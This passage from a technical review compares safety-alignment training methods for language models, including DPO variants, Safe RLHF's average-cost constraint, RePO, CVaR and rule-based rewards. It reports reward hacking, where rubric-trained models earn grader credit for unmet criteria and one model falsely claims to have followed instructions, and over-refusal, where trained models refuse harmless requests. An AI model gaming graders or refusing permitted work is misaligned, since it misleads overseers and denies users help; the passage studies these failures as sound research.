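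$$L_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta b).$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on a refusal that follows a harmful beginning of random length, as in recovery training. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the harmful answer becomes unlikely. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to refusal tokens that are much more probable under a safety-trained model than under the reference model.

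Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using held-out harmful prompts, several kinds of attack and a check for over-refusal. They report substantially fewer successful attacks, particularly when the attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer or appends an optimised string to the prompt. Recovery training alone helps when the attacker supplies the start of the answer, so the gain over plain DPO doesn't come only from fixing the fading training signal.

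In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) compare DPO with three other losses. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the squared error (a − b − 1/(2κ))², which penalises the margin a − b for exceeding the fixed target 1/(2κ) as well as for falling short of it. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO with safety labels, adds a margin when only one response is safe. It reverses pairs whose preferred response is the unsafe one, drops pairs with two unsafe responses, and keeps pairs of two refusals.

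The third loss, Suan, is the paper's own method. Its preference term is −log σ(log π_θ(y⁺|x) − log π_θ(y⁻|x) + τ), which leaves out the reference model, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect. A second term, β[log cosh(a/2) + log cosh(b/2)], penalises any change in either response's probability. The gradient of this second term is bounded, so it can't overwhelm the preference term when a response's probability changes a lot.

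The next table applies these formulas to the worked example, with β and κ set to 0.1, τ set to 1, and no harmful beginning in DOOR. The margin has grown by 19 in both outcomes.

| Loss | Before training | Refusal falls to −20, harmful answer to −40 | Refusal rises to −3, harmful answer falls to −23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| IPO | 25 | 196 | 196 |
| DOOR | 18.9 | 20.7 | 6.4 |
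| Suan | 0.13 | 2.31 | 0.82 |

DPO and IPO assign the same value to both outcomes. IPO penalises them because 19 exceeds its target of 5, but its loss would be zero with the refusal at −20 and the harmful answer at −26. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO. DOOR and Suan both score the outcome with the rarer refusal as worse, but DOOR still allows milder displacement. If the refusal fell only to −10 while the harmful answer fell to −40, the DOOR loss would improve from 18.9 to 10.7.

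Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families, starting from versions without previous safety training. They first applied SFT on general instructions and then each preference loss on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. DPO and SafeDPO were among the best at preventing harmful responses, but the resulting models refused more harmless prompts and gave lower-quality answers. IPO kept over-refusal low but made the models only marginally safer. Suan came close to DPO on safety without the increase in over-refusal. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but ran the other methods with their published defaults. When they also varied β for DPO and SafeDPO on one model, Suan still did better on over-refusal and helpfulness.

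In an experiment with Gemma-2, DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred responses much less likely, while Suan made them barely less likely. This displacement occurred with a method that made models safer overall, whereas in Razin and colleagues' experiment displacement made models less safe. The difference is probably due to the data. Razin and colleagues started with models that already refused and trained them mostly on pairs of refusals, while Cherednichenko and Klypa's models had much less refusal behaviour to lose.

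Their tests also show how a harmfulness score can mislead. With β at 0.01, DPO damaged Llama-3.1 so badly that its attack success rate was no longer meaningful, because a model that writes nonsense gives no harmful instructions but doesn't refuse properly either.

Two other repairs have been tested for safety. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately adjust the strength of training on the preferred and dispreferred responses, according to a measure of mutual information. They report better safety with competitive general ability. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) instead select training pairs by the difference between the two responses' embeddings, choosing pairs whose differences are large and point in varied directions. Training on 30,000 of 259,000 pairs (11.6%) recovered most of the safety gain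 from the full data. Like CHES filtering, this method tends to exclude pairs of near-identical responses, although its purpose is to reduce redundancy rather than displacement.

### Repairs tested only on general preferences

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation, which adds a term to DPO that keeps the target margin from being negative. In standard DPO, the target is the reference model's margin, which is negative whenever the reference model favours the wrong response. Their tests used general preference benchmarks, so the method's effect on refusals is unknown.

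*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let t be the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability. The usual Kullback–Leibler penalty averages t log t over all responses, weighted by their reference probabilities. Taken alone, t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The few responses in a training set can all shrink to 37% of their reference probabilities, although the full set of responses can't, because its probabilities must sum to 1.

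Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF problem in which the penalty applies only to the responses in the data. At any optimum of that version, those responses have at most 37% of their reference probability if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet with only two responses per prompt in the data.

Their alternative, SQUAREDPO, uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. This function isn't convex, and they prove that it doesn't have to be. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and found less displacement than with DPO and competitive results on general chat benchmarks.

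The new penalty removes one source of pressure towards lower probabilities, but it doesn't rule out displacement. In the worked example, the SQUAREDPO loss falls almost to zero when the refusal drops to −20 and the harmful answer to −40. SQUAREDPO does stop pushing much earlier than DPO. With β at 0.1, its loss is already close to zero once the refusal is 7 times rarer and the harmful answer 55 times rarer, while the DPO loss is still 0.60.

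Filtering by CHES discards pairs of similar responses. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead try to learn from such pairs without differentiating a loss on them. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer. For each change, it checks whether the preferred response has become more likely and the other less likely, then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. A change that makes both responses less likely fails the check, even if it widens the margin between them. The researchers report better win rates on general chat benchmarks for models from several families, and changes in the pairs' probabilities consistent with less displacement.

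ComPO has not been tested on refusals in a comparable way. If both responses in a pair are refusals, a change that passes the check makes one refusal more likely and the other less likely, so the overall refusal rate may not change.

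## Limiting average harm instead of every harmful answer

Preference training compares answers in pairs, but a developer can also give each answer its own harm score and limit that score. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to be as helpful as possible without ever giving a harmful answer. This was too difficult to enforce for every possible answer, so they required the harm score to be low on average. Over three rounds of training, the share of Alpaca-7B's answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Many later methods limit the same average, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the approach without changing the model's parameters. However, a model can meet this limit even if many of its answers are harmful.

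### A cost model with its boundary at zero

Annotators for Safe RLHF judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and they also picked the more harmful response in each pair. Dai and colleagues used both kinds of judgement to train a cost model C, which gives each response a score. Let y_w be the more harmful response in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss is

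$$L_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(x,y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(x,y_l))\big].$$

The comparison part is the usual reward-model loss, applied to harm instead of quality. Alone, it would leave the zero point arbitrary, because adding 3 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores. The label part fixes the zero point by pushing the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a score of zero.

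The sign of the cost therefore represents the yes-or-no criterion, while its size is graded. The comparisons seem to make the size more useful, since harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier's scores as costs.

### Why the average can hide harmful answers

The original constraint is C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model can generate. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that this is hard to achieve with a neural network because it covers every possible response. Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the expected cost,

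$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger d demands a lower average. To combine this limit with the helpfulness reward R, they use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the cost that changes during training:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big\{-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big\}.$$

Reinforcement learning trains the model on the reward minus λ times the cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls towards zero while it is below. Adjusting λ this way gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. But the penalty for harmful answers also shrinks once the average cost is below the limit, however many harmful answers remain.

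In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use two prompts to illustrate the problem, which they call safety compensation. If the answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the answer to the other has a cost of +5, the average is −2.5. The constraint therefore holds with d = 0, even though the second answer is unsafe.

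The share of unsafe answers can be much higher. If safe answers have a cost of −10 and unsafe ones a cost of 0.5, the constraint with d = 0 still holds when 95% of answers are unsafe. A positive d helps only if the costs have a lower limit. When no cost is below −B, the average is at least −B times the share of safe answers, so that share must be at least d/B. With B = 20 and d = 10, half of the answers can still be unsafe. If the cost were 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, the average cost would equal the share of unsafe answers, so limiting the average would limit that share directly.

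A trained model can have lower average harm than another and still give more harmful answers, as an evaluation in *SafeDPO* by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) shows. They scored Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, the DPO variant with safety labels, using a cost model very similar to the one used to train Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF had the lower average cost (−11.8 against −7.7), but a larger share of SafeDPO's answers were safe (96% against 91%).

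### Penalising only the harmful answers

Peng and colleagues remove the credit for very safe answers. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost with its positive part, max(C, 0), before averaging:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big\{-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),0)\big]\Big\},$$

plus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the two-prompt example, the average positive part is 2.5, so the harmful answer now counts. The positive part is never negative, and its average is zero only if no answer has a positive cost. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that the problem is equivalent to the original constraint on every answer. The proof lets λ grow without limit, but in practice they cap it. During training they sort each batch by cost, train on helpfulness alone for the safe answers, and subtract the weighted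 cost only for the unsafe ones.

Researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF on three sets of training prompts, with five runs of each. Alpaca-7B's initial average cost was above zero on one set, near zero on another and below zero on the third. On the third set, the average already met the constraint even though nearly half of the answers were unsafe, and Safe RLHF made the model no safer. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 samples in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few under RePO.

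The next table shows results on held-out prompts. The cost model is the same one that supplied the training signal. GPT-4o judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
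| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF met the average constraint comfortably, but nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe according to the same cost model. The comparison with RePO does not isolate the effect of the positive part, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. They used a published Safe RLHF model for Alpaca, and on Llama they gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times higher than Safe RLHF's. RePO also lowered the average cost further, so some of its advantage may come from more effective training overall.

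RePO also has a weakness, because its penalty adds up the sizes of violations without counting them. Ten answers with a cost of 0.1 add as much to the penalty as one answer with a cost of 1.0, so the average positive part of the cost can be close to zero while a large share of answers is just over the boundary. If λ is capped, the gain in reward from such an answer can also exceed its penalty.

A fixed penalty K for every unsafe answer would count violations, and reinforcement learning can use one directly. Kim and colleagues analyse this penalty as a step in a proof. Suppose the reference model gives safe answers to a prompt a total probability of at least δ. The optimal policy then gives unsafe answers a probability of at most ε if

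$$K \ge (R_{\max} - R_{\min}) + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 10, β = 0.1, and a reference model that answers safely only 1% of the time, a penalty of about 11.2 is enough to reduce the probability of an unsafe answer to 0.1%. This holds at the optimum, which training may not reach. A fixed penalty is also the same whether an answer barely fails the safety criterion or fails it badly, so it doesn't steer training toward safer answers when all sampled answers are unsafe.

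### Controlling the worst answers

Another option is to average only over the worst answers. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a standard measure that averages outcomes over the worst share α of cases. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

Limiting this tail average would also limit the share of unsafe answers. If the worst 5% of answers have an average cost of zero or less, the least harmful of them can't have a positive cost, so at most 5% of all answers are unsafe. The two-prompt example fails this test because its worst 5% have an average cost of +5.

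Liu and colleagues maximise the tail average of the reward for each prompt and then average over prompts, rather than imposing such a limit, so a prompt with very safe answers can still compensate for one with harmful answers. In their experiments, the choice of α mattered. They trained a very small model, Pythia-70M, with an earlier risk-averse method, once on the worst tenth of answers and once on the worst nine tenths. The model trained on the worst tenth had an average cost of −8.48 over its worst fifth of answers, compared with −5.57 for the other. Over the worst four fifths, the costs were much closer, at −9.14 and −8.74. Their own method trains a single model whose α users can set when it generates text, and it did nearly as well as models trained separately for each α.

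Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Let Q(q) be the cost below which a share q of a model's answers falls. The new model's costs are stochastically smaller if its Q(q) is no higher than the reference model's at any q, so that it does at least as well on its worst answers, its median answer and its best ones. Because this is hard to optimise directly, their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires

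$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where the weights w(q) can emphasise the costliest answers.

This constraint adds up the improvements and leaves out the places where the new model is worse. Suppose all of the reference model's answers have a cost of 0, while 90% of the new model's answers have a cost of −12 and the other 10% have a cost of +5. The improvements add up to 10.8, so the constraint holds for κ = 10, although a tenth of the answers have become harmful. With equal weights, RAD is even looser than a limit on the average. The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so any model that lowers its average cost by κ also satisfies RAD. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the deteriorations vanish, and say that these typically approach zero near the end of training.

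They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each set of weights, using reward and cost models fitted to *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety comparisons. The table gives the share of answers the cost model rated safe. It also gives the shares of prompts from HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests, on which GPT-4o-mini judged each RAD model's answer less harmful and more harmful than Safe RLHF's. The rest were ties.

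| Method | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, as the looser constraint would suggest. The gains came from weights that emphasise the answers with the highest cost, although CVaR's difference on HarmBench is within the variation between runs. The CVaR model gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF despite a higher average cost, so ranking the models by average cost would again mislead someone who wants few violations. Its answers scored lower on helpfulness, however.

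*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that a trained model satisfies the method's constraint. Even with more certainty about the average harm, safe answers can compensate for harmful ones.

### Keeping the constraint on every answer

Kim and colleagues claim that SafeDPO solves the original problem without relaxing it. They set the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best policy gives each safe answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) and each unsafe answer zero probability. They derive SafeDPO's loss from this policy. It is the DPO loss on preference pairs that have been reordered or dropped according to their safety labels.

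The extra margin for pairs with one safe response makes a low loss harder to reach. In Kim and colleagues' main settings, the margin is 10 and β is 0.1, so the safe response's log-probability has to rise by 100 relative to the unsafe one's before the loss on the pair falls to 0.69. Without the extra margin, the loss starts at 0.69.

The stated assumptions are mild: rewards must be bounded, and the reference model must give safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt, which is plausible because a refusal is always possible. These assumptions are not enough to show that a trained model will match the best policy. A language model with finite logits gives every response a positive probability, so the probability of an unsafe response can approach zero but never reach it. The loss also covers only the answers in the dataset, although the constraint applies to all possible answers,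 and prompts whose recorded responses are all unsafe contribute nothing to the loss. Like DPO's loss, it also allows likelihood displacement.

SafeDPO was about as safe as Safe RLHF when people judged the answers. Five annotators rated two answers to each of 100 prompts, and they judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% of Safe RLHF's. On XSTest, where GPT-5.1 graded the answers, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the harmful prompts, while 15.5% of Safe RLHF's answers were harmful. But SafeDPO also refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strict constraint, although they didn't test that explanation on XSTest. Du and colleagues argue that SafeDPO learns costs inefficiently. They return to the average constraint and report a considerably better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

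*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) defends limiting average harm on principle. It argues that enforcing safety on each answer would require a limit on the worst case over all possible responses, which would make training brittle because it would focus on the largest violation. This is a good objection to requiring every possible answer to be safe, but it doesn't apply to the share of unsafe answers or to RePO's penalty, because both are averages over sampled answers and involve no search for a worst case.

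Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces the changing λ with a fixed one and uses the penalty λ max(E[C] − d, 0). They prove that the optimal policy exceeds the limit d by an amount that shrinks as λ grows. Unlike RePO, CS-RLHF averages the costs before taking the positive part, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, the average is −2.5 and the penalty is zero.

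The cost model reduces the problem because its scores are probabilities between 0 and 1. A very safe answer can offset a harmful one by at most d, the limit on the average score. If the average is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of answers can score above one half. Safe RLHF's unbounded scores provide no such limit on the share of answers classified as unsafe.

### Errors in the cost model

Even a model that satisfied C(x, y) ≤ 0 on every answer could still give harmful answers if the cost model misclassified them. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round of training, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. SafeDPO has no cost model, but it depends on the same kind of safety labels and learns any mistakes in them.

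Optimisation can make such errors worse by favouring answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. When Kim and colleagues scored Safe RLHF with models closely related to its own reward and cost models, it averaged far higher on helpfulness and harmlessness than the other methods. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used independent evaluators. The held-out cost scores for RePO and RAD raise the same concern because they come from the cost models used in training. Liu and colleagues partly address this with a separate grader.

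If annotators' rankings agree with their labels, the comparisons in Safe RLHF's cost loss can't by themselves carry a safe response's score above zero at the optimum. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons corrupt the loss's zero point. They note that k responses to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons could push a safe response above zero merely because other responses are safer. This count assumes that each label enters the loss once, but in the loss that Dai and colleagues give, every comparison comes with a label term for each of its two responses. Suppose the highest-scoring safe response had a score of zero or more. Each comparison with another safe response would push its score up with a derivative of at most one half, and the matching label term would push it down with a derivative of at least one half. Comparisons with unsafe responses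 would push it further down.

Pandit and colleagues also find that the cost model reacts to keywords. For example, it rated a refusal as unsafe when the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They trained their own cost model on 2,500 responses with safe or unsafe labels and no comparisons, then had experts check both models' ratings of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF. The old model rated 94 answers as safe, and the new one rated 786 as safe, of which the experts confirmed 714. The old model therefore rejected hundreds of safe answers, which is hard to reconcile with the 90.6% it accepted in Peng and colleagues' test, even though the prompts were different.

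Rejecting safe answers mainly makes the language model less helpful, whereas accepting harmful ones defeats the constraint. The experts judged about 9% of the answers that each cost model accepted to be unsafe (8 of 94 for the old model and 72 of 786 for the new one).

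## Turning written rules into a weighted score

A cost model learns what counts as harmful from labelled examples. A developer with a written policy can instead have a language model check each response against the policy's rules, then turn the results into a reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since launching GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

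Converting the yes-or-no rules into a weighted-sum reward loses part of the original rules at each step. An answer's strengths can offset a rule that the same answer breaks, whereas in Safe RLHF very safe answers can offset harmful ones.

### From rules to probabilities

Under the example policy of Mu and colleagues, the model should respond to a request for a C++ malware program with a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. It should refuse requests about self-harm more sympathetically and answer harmless requests in full. The type of request alone determines whether the model should refuse, unlike in OpenAI's later safe-completions approach.

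Mu and colleagues split the policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. They use 15 for hard refusals, including "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". They found that language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they apply a whole policy at once. But the rule-based part of the reward can't penalise a fault that no proposition describes.

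A grader then reads the prompt, the response and a description of one proposition, and answers yes or no. The method uses the probabilities of these two answers to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. If the probability of disallowed content falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward changes, although the more likely answer is "no" in both cases. The probability doesn't measure severity, since a grader can assign the same probability to one usable line of malware as to a complete program.

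The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand, used them to tune the grader's instructions, and measured the accuracy of four sizes of grader on them. The smallest grader judged 43.8% of the propositions correctly, which is worse than guessing, and the largest 93.6%. Even the largest often makes mistakes when it has to judge many propositions. If its errors were independent, it would get all 15 hard-refusal propositions right for only 37% of responses, which is the product of its accuracies on them. Some errors matter more than others, and the largest grader was 96.9% accurate on disallowed content but only 82.9% accurate, its lowest score, on whether a response fully complies.

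### Multiplying the probabilities

Some combinations of propositions matter more than single propositions, so Mu and colleagues define five classes of response: ideal, acceptable but imperfect in style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. They estimate the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then dividing by the total for all five classes so that the results sum to 1.

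Multiplying the propositions' probabilities gives the right joint probability only if the propositions are independent. For example, a grader might assign a probability of 0.7 to each of three statements about a refusal that contains one sarcastic remark: the response isn't judgmental, isn't insulting and isn't threatening. If all three depend on how one reads that remark, they are true or false together, so the probability that all of them hold is 0.7, but multiplying gives 0.34.

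The error can also go the other way. Suppose an ambiguous reply either refuses and adds unwanted content or does neither, and both readings are equally likely. Neither reading is an ideal refusal, but multiplying the probability that the reply refuses (0.5) by the probability that it adds nothing unwanted (0.5) gives 0.25. Dividing by the total can also hide a poor fit. If the product is 0.02 for the ideal class and 0.005 for each of the other four, the ideal class gets a probability of 50%.

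### Adding up the score

For a hard refusal, the 15 proposition probabilities and five class probabilities make 20 features, written φ₁ to φ₂₀. The total reward for response y to prompt x is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where R_help comes from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each prompt. For a request like the one for malware, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response containing the requested content. For every pair in which y_a should rank above y_b, they minimise the hinge loss

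$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big).$$

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are few of them.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. For simplicity, the only feature is the probability of disallowed content, and its weight is −4.

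| Response | Helpfulness reward | Probability of disallowed content | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Malware from the fitting data | 2 | 0.98 | −1.92 |
| Malware presented as a coding lesson | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| More polished malware | 6 | 0.98 | 2.08 |

The refusal scores 1.84 higher than the malware in the fitting data, so the hinge loss is zero and does not increase the penalty. In reinforcement learning, the model might then produce the other two responses, which both score higher than the refusal. The coding lesson does so because the grader assigns only a 60% probability that it breaks the rule. A full penalty of 4 would have reduced its total to −1. The polished malware scores higher even with a nearly full penalty, because its helpfulness reward is higher than any in the fitting data.

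If the grader were certain, a penalty larger than the whole range of the helpfulness reward would prevent this, as in Kim and colleagues' analysis of fixed penalties. OpenAI has the weaker aim of making the rules strong enough to enforce the safety preferences without changing the final reward more than necessary.

The size of the weights mattered in experiments with a medium-sized model. When Mu and colleagues set the class weights by hand between −1 and 1, 2.9% of the model's responses to prompts requiring a hard refusal had the ideal style. Weights ten times larger raised this to 67.5%, and fitted weights raised it to 76.7%. With the larger hand-set weights, the model was safer than with the fitted ones but refused more harmless requests.

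In another experiment, they removed the helpfulness reward from all safety-related prompts. The share of responses without disallowed content stayed about the same (94.1%, compared with 94.5%), which suggests that helpfulness outweighing the rules was not the main cause of the remaining unsafe responses. However, the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

### Checking the ranking before training

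Reinforcement learning is slow and expensive, so Mu and colleagues first test the reward on generated responses that they kept out of the fitting. They take every comparison between an ideal response and another response to the same prompt, and count how often the reward ranks the other one higher. The helpfulness reward alone barely distinguished perfect refusals from flawed ones or from disallowed content. With the rules added, the error rate depended on the size of the grader:

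| Grader | Proposition accuracy | Errors, hard refusals | Errors, soft refusals | Errors, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The extra-small grader misranked only 5.2% of the hard-refusal comparisons, although it was right about disallowed content 7.4% of the time. The fitted weights probably explain this, because an answer that is reliably wrong becomes useful once its weight has the opposite sign. A low ranking error is therefore weak evidence that the grader applies the rules correctly. The ranking error also leaves out comparisons between two non-ideal responses, so it would not change if the reward ranked malware above a judgmental refusal.

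A more basic limit is that the check uses responses written in advance, while reinforcement learning produces new ones. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, found that more accurate ranking before training can be followed by worse rule-following afterward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several reward models that check responses against written criteria. Of these, Rubric-ARM ranked pairs of responses more accurately on average than Rubric-RM (66.3% against 63.9%).

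Liu and Wang then tested the trained models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 72.1% to 75.0% with Rubric-RM but fell to 63.4% with Rubric-ARM, although the Rubric-ARM model's score on a general chat benchmark rose by 9.1 points. That model explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses, compared with one for the original model. A grader that only reads the text may count such claims as evidence of compliance, so their own grader runs a program to count words and check other mechanical rules.

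### How the trained models behaved

Mu and colleagues compared three large models: one trained only on helpfulness data, one also trained on human comparisons of responses to safety prompts, and one trained with the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model each came from.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
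|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, but the safety column overstates how safe the rule-trained and helpfulness-only models were on harmful requests, because it also counts responses to harmless ones. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal. If all the unsafe responses came from those 70, the rule-trained model failed on about one in seven of them and the helpfulness-only model on about a third. On 790 prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe, automated scoring found disallowed content in 4.0% of the rule-trained model's responses and 30.7% of the helpfulness-only model's.

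The reward accounts for only part of the improvement, because the rule-trained model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the generated ideal responses. In the medium-sized model, this fine-tuning alone improved safety moderately, and the rule-based reward improved it further.

The human-data model in the table was a second attempt. The model from the first run had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless test prompt. Only a third of the harmless training prompts had included a refusal as an example of a bad response, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training set. Mu and colleagues corrected the data by replacing one weaker response to each harmless prompt with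 a refusal. A rule-based reward avoids this fault because it directly penalises refusals of harmless requests.

Mu and colleagues reuse the propositions and the grader from training in their automated tests, so a response that exploits a grader's mistake could earn both a high reward and a good test result. They acknowledge this risk of correlated errors. The tests use new prompts, turn the probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts, and leave out the fitted weights, but none of these changes corrects the grader's mistakes. The human evaluation and the checks with other classifiers are therefore better evidence. For any test before release, it matters that the evaluation graders are independent of the one used in training.

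### Higher scores without following the rubric

Researchers have since extended the idea to rubrics, lists of criteria written for individual prompts. A grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Most of this work concerns medical, scientific or general questions rather than refusals, but it measures how models respond to a weighted sum of rules.

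Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, and counted a mark as incorrect if three frontier models from different companies all judged that the response didn't meet the criterion.

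With the weak grader, the share of incorrect new credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept rising, but the reward calculated from the three frontier models' verdicts levelled off. With the stronger grader, the incorrect share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Both graders mistakenly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required statement, or covered the right topic without making the specific claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related error, "vacuous credit", in which generic safety advice earns a high score although the required content is missing.

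A stronger grader didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run that used one, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and the trained model's responses had become more complete but also longer and less accurate. Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet is a surrogate gap, but the preference for the original model isn't, because it comes from an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

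The weighted sum can itself cause harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics. The model's score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the response gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Before training, the researchers had edited responses to see how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

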